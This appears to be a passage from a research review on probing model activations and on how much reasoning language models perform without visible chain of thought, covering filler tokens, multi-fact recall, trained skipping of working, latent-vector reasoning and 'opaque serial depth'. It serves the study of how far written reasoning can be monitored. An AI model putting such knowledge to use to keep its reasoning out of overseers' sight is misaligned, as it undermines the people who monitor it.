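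A probe can also score low because it misses information that is present. To test for this, the researchers added the right candidate's vector to Qwen3.5-4B's activations on DecisionDepth and retrained the final-answer probe. It scored 0.975 with the vector at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth of that strength and 0.249 at about a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 with nothing added. The probe would therefore have detected a clear signal of this form. On the logical deduction puzzles, it missed the signal at a tenth of full strength, so its low score there is weaker evidence that the information is missing.

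Planting a signal shows only whether a probe can detect an answer encoded in the planted form. In another test, a probe at the end of MMLU prompts found an option planted at a tenth of full strength 88% of the time, but found the model's real answer only 27% of the time, with chance at 25%. Yet language models answer most MMLU questions correctly without any reasoning. The model may compute the answer only in the few forward passes after the prompt, or it may encode the answer in a way this probe cannot detect.

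In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing that information. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no new probe did clearly better than guessing the most common label. They tested BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. A probe was 85% accurate at identifying where phrases begin, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Removing the distinction between nouns, verbs and other word classes lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%, so most of the loss came from removing the word-class information.

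A probe can also combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of separate features and examined a probe that classifies statements as true or false. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

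A test that removes the information a probe reads has to measure the effect on the final answer. The model uses information about the next name at least to write that name, so removing it should change the next word whether or not it affects the final answer. Han and colleagues tried a related test on Qwen3.5-4B. Before the model named one candidate, they replaced its activations with those from just before it named another. The next name changed to the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement activations came from a random position in the chain of thought. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. They treat this test as exploratory. The model could still draw on everything it had written before the swap, so its final answer may depend on information stored at other positions.

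### Findings that the confound threatens

Confusing the next word with the final answer matters most when a probe is read while the model is naming the candidates it is choosing between. When an ordinary answer probe is trained on a whole chain of reasoning, the next answer mentioned is often also the final one, especially near the end. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, studied a similar correlation by training probes to score restaurant reviews for service, using data in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Among the probes for Qwen2.5-7B that were as accurate as the best one, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between a good and a bad rating. Training on data without this correlation reduced the effect to between 2% and 28%.

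Han and colleagues trained a separate probe for each target, so no one has tested whether existing answer probes have picked up the next mention in this way. This problem is most likely to affect the readings that Boppana and colleagues took while the model's reasoning discussed lettered options. It probably doesn't explain all of their early readings on MMLU, for two reasons. An attention probe of the same kind found the final answer in Qwen3-8B even when the next letter mentioned was different. Forced answers, which don't use a trained probe, also matched the final answer early.

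Xu and colleagues found that a probe can read the answers to counting and graph problems only when the written work is finished. The model is then about to state its answer, so the sudden rise in the probe's accuracy may reflect the next word as well as the completed calculation. The next word cannot explain why accuracy was at chance before that point.

A probe may also score highly by picking up information already in the visible text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that, while a model is writing an answer, probes of its activations predict whether the answer is correct no better than a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text.

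A probe applied before any reasoning is less likely to pick up the next word instead of the final answer. Cox and colleagues probed the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin an explanation rather than state its answer.

As with the anachronism questions, such a probe may still pick up the question's wording rather than the model's judgement. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. If a test mixes easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can succeed by detecting mentions of 2025. The paper therefore adds obscure older questions that the model gets wrong and, as Mendi and Bent did, compares the probe with a classifier that uses only the prompt.

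## How scale and training move the limit

Whether a task forces a model to write out its steps depends on the model as well as the task. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, asked GPT-4 to multiply two four-digit numbers without showing any working, and it was right 4% of the time. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave newer models the same kind of problem with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.2 got 33% right, Claude Opus 4.5 72% and GPT-5.5 98.5%. Lanham et al. and Boppana et al. also found that larger models rely less on written reasoning for the same questions.

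### Competition problems without reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this progress by how long problems take people to solve. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025), he estimated that Opus 4.5, answering without visible reasoning, has an even chance of solving a competition problem that takes a strong high-school student about 3.5 minutes. This time had doubled about every nine months over successive models.

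Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) describes the test, which has 907 problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. Each prompt included ten other problems with their answers but no working. Where the interface allowed it, Greenblatt started the model's reply with "Answer:" so the number had to come next. He avoided better-known tests because Opus 4.5 could answer 80% to 90% of their questions directly, regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised them.

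One problem is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle has 7 possible partners, the next free one has 5 and the one after that has 3, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right, but it failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, of which there are 8.

To turn such results into a time, Greenblatt used a method that fits a curve of the form

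P(correct) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the time a person needs for the problem and β sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. At t = h the probability is 50%, so h is the horizon.

The weak point is t, because nobody timed students solving the problems. Instead, Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a selective American math competition. If every estimate were double the true time, the horizon would also be twice too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that differ between easy and hard problems would distort both. Greenblatt thinks the estimates probably mean little below half a minute, which makes the figures for the weakest models unreliable. Human minutes are also a poor measure of serial depth, since a person may spend most of the time on arithmetic that a model can do in parallel.

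Newer models have come out since December 2025. Baherwani and colleagues followed Greenblatt's design to build arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. Without reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 46% of them and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%. But the researchers could not write the start of GPT-5.5's replies, and they warn that its scores may depend partly on which replies they could count.

### Filler tokens and repeated problems

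Models can also do more without reasoning if there is more text between the question and the answer, even if the text is meaningless. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from such filler. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each competition problem, and Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. Stating the problem five times had the same effect. These are the results for some of the models he tested, in percent correct:

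| Model | Problem once | Problem and filler | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

Claude 3 Opus was the first model to benefit measurably from repeats. For models that did benefit, repeats multiplied the horizon by about 1.3, which is equivalent to less than four months of progress at the pace Greenblatt measured.

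The prompt included a sentence saying that the filler would give the model extra space to process the problem, and this encouragement could have caused the gain. To test this, Greenblatt kept the sentence and removed the filler. Accuracy was 45.8%, barely above the original 45.2%. With the filler but without the sentence, accuracy was 50.4%.

Filler doesn't always help. On nested arithmetic, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, while stating the problem ten times raised it to 68%. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler and found that the best kind depended on the model, the task and the number of worked examples. In one of their tests on Qwen3-235B, filler raised accuracy on multiplication even when they blocked the filler positions from receiving information from earlier text. The model can't have computed anything about the question at those positions,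 so some of the gain must have another cause, such as a change in how the model distributes its attention.

### More positions, same depth

Each filler token gives the network another position at which to compute, but it doesn't let the network perform more steps in sequence. A vector at layer 10 can depend only on results from layer 9 or below, at its own or earlier positions. In a network with L layers, any path from the question to the answer therefore passes through at most L layers, even with 300 filler tokens in between. If the model instead writes T tokens of its own before the answer, the path can pass through up to (T + 1) × L layers.

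Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens at the filler positions. One of their tasks gives the model equations such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21" and asks for 3da − 79. The successive values are 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%. On their tasks, filler helped only if it came after the question, where the model can use the whole problem at the filler positions.

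Brauer and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to its activations at every layer to see which values it was representing. Without filler, the values appeared in order from earlier to later layers at the position where the answer begins. With 25 dots as filler, they appeared in the same layer order but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to give an ordinary forward pass more positions to compute in, without turning it into step-by-step reasoning. The researchers base this comparison on averaged plots for one task and do not claim that the two algorithms differ.

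They also replaced the stored activations at the filler positions with those from a problem that had the same arithmetic but a different middle value. This changed 35% of the answers, but only 6% became the other problem's answer. The model was using the information at those positions, though most changes just made its answer wrong.

Extra positions can still help with a task that has many dependent steps, as Greenblatt points out. A model that must hold several intermediate values in the vector at one position may mix them up, and more positions let it keep them apart. With more positions, the model may also find a parallel method that needs fewer layers, as in the cup problem. But filler isn't enough when every method for the task needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform.

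### Chaining remembered facts

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt tested whether models can chain two or three facts without visible reasoning. One type of two-fact question is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + the atomic number of technetium)?" The model has to recall that technetium is element 43, and then that George de Hevesy won the prize for 1943. In a three-fact question, the model has to recall Pushkin's age at death (37), the 37th state to join the US (Nebraska), and that state's flower (the goldenrod).

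| Model | Two facts | Two facts, with filler | Three facts | Three facts, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. GPT-4 had scored 9.7% with two facts and 3.9% with three. (Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated its scores at just under 10%.)

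Missing knowledge does not explain the failures, since Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly and got 96.8% of the chains right with written reasoning. Without it, Opus 4.5 did worse on the chains than the older Opus 4, even though it is better at competition mathematics. A model's limit on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its limit on another.

Language models recall several independent facts much more easily than a series of facts in which each lookup depends on the one before. Opus 4.5 was right in all 128 attempts when asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76). It failed in all 128 when asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). The second sum is easier, but the model can't look up the element until it knows the sum. On a larger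 set of such questions, Opus 4.5 got 86% right when asked only for the sum, but only 7% when asked for the element with that atomic number.

A shortage of layers doesn't fully explain the limit either. Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, so the model could look them up instead of recalling them. With the tables and the question repeated, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all two- and three-step questions and more than 75% of four-step questions. The network evidently has enough layers for at least four dependent lookups when it reads the facts from the prompt.

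Where a model stores its facts may explain the difference. Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), in which models identified the middle item of a two-step question in early layers and worked on the second step in later ones. Copying activations from a later layer back to an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. By the time a model has found the middle item, it may already have passed some of the layers that hold the next fact. Writing the item down solves this, because the next forward pass starts at the first layer.

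### Teaching a model to skip its working

Training can change what a model does without writing, even if its number of layers stays the same. Deng and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 12 layers, to multiply numbers by writing out partial products. For 12 × 34, these are 48 and 360, which add up to 408. They then deleted the working a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and continued the training after each deletion. If the working is z₁, …, zₘ and the first s tokens have been removed, the model learns to maximise

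log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x),

where x is the problem and y the answer. As s rises from 0 to m, the model has to do more of the calculation without writing it down. The next table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full written working | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Working removed gradually | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

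For multiplication of nine-digit numbers, the working that the model no longer writes out was about 246 tokens long. The model still takes many passes to produce the answer, because it writes up to 18 digits one at a time, starting with the last. But the model trained only on answers also writes them digit by digit and gets none of these problems right, so the extra passes alone don't explain the improvement.

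In an experiment with seven-digit numbers, gradual removal worked less well when Deng and colleagues deleted tokens twice as fast or started from the end of the working. With eleven-digit numbers, the model could not learn to answer without any written working, but its accuracy stayed above 70% when it wrote only part of it. Results were more modest on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where Mistral 7B solved 38% when trained on answers alone, 51% after gradual removal and 68% with written steps.

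These experiments distinguish what an architecture allows from what a model has learned. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so complexity theory gives no reason to expect a network with a fixed number of layers to need written steps for it. GPT-2 Small's success with nine-digit numbers shows that 12 layers are enough for that length, even though ordinary training on answers had failed at five digits. A failure, such as the one at eleven digits, is much weaker evidence about what the architecture can do, because another training method might succeed.

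*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a model trained with this gradual removal. A middle digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits far apart in the problem, as well as on carries from the digits to its right. The model had learned these long-range connections, but the paper concludes that ordinary next-token training does not lead a model to learn them.

Training also affects whether models can combine facts without visible reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports that models, including GPT-4o, could not combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning. They could sometimes combine one invented fact with one they already knew, although this took the same number of steps.

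In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training data contained all the individual facts, but chains of facts for only 90% of the entities. On two-step chains about the remaining 10%, a model trained to answer directly got 0% right, and one trained to write the middle step got 100%. Both got 100% on chains about the other entities. The direct model may have memorised those chains, or it may have learned to use a fact as a second step only where the training data required it.

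Written steps did not help with every task. When a model had to find the one entity that met two conditions, 93% of its written steps were correct but only 1% of its answers were. Pengmei and colleagues also found that, early in training, models often gave correct answers after skipping the written steps or getting them wrong. Later in training, the steps and answers came to agree, so whether a model's answer follows from its written steps can depend on how long it has trained.

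Training models to make better use of filler has been less successful. Baherwani and colleagues tried two methods on Qwen3-235B, reinforcement learning and training on examples. Reinforcement learning gave the model strong preferences for certain filler, such as colours and fruits, but neither method produced a lasting gain in accuracy from filler.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models lengthen the serial path without writing text. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two of them, Coconut and CODI. Instead of choosing a token, such a model takes the vector hₜ from its last layer and feeds it back to the first layer as the next input:

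eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ),

where g either leaves the vector unchanged or transforms it in a way learned in training. After K of these latent steps, the model writes its answer. Like a written token, each step returns a late result to the first layer, so the longest path grows with K, which it does not do with filler. To train Coconut, developers gradually replace parts of a written chain with latent steps. CODI learns to match the activations that the same network has just before its answer when it writes out its reasoning.

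Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether a small CODI model with three layers uses its six latent steps to work through a calculation in order. Each state depends on the one before:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50).

With two or three updates, the intermediate states were readable at the latent positions. In the two-update version, swapping the activations at the first latent positions changed the answer, so the model was using those activations. With four or more updates, only the last one or two intermediate states were reliably readable.

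Liang and Pan explain this partly by how much information about earlier states the model has to retain. If xₜ is 10, previous states of 3 and 8 both give 31, because 81 leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 50. Such updates erase information about earlier states, so the model often needs only the later part of the calculation. If the modulus is prime, every update with a nonzero xₜ can be reversed, so no information is lost. With prime moduli, accuracy fell, and the intermediate states became hard to read or disappeared. The number of updates alone therefore does not predict when the model stops working step by step.

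A model given a longer path may not use it. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing Coconut's latent vectors had little effect on its answers, and suggested that its gains may come from shortcuts in the data. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed latent steps one at a time and found that the steps had different functions, which they would not expect if each step only added depth.

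If developers trained large models to use latent steps well, tasks that now require written reasoning might no longer need it. Opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound on the computation between readable tokens, measures how much unwritten reasoning an architecture allows. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the idea into a specific measure, to support its proposal that AI companies disclose how much of this reasoning their architectures allow.
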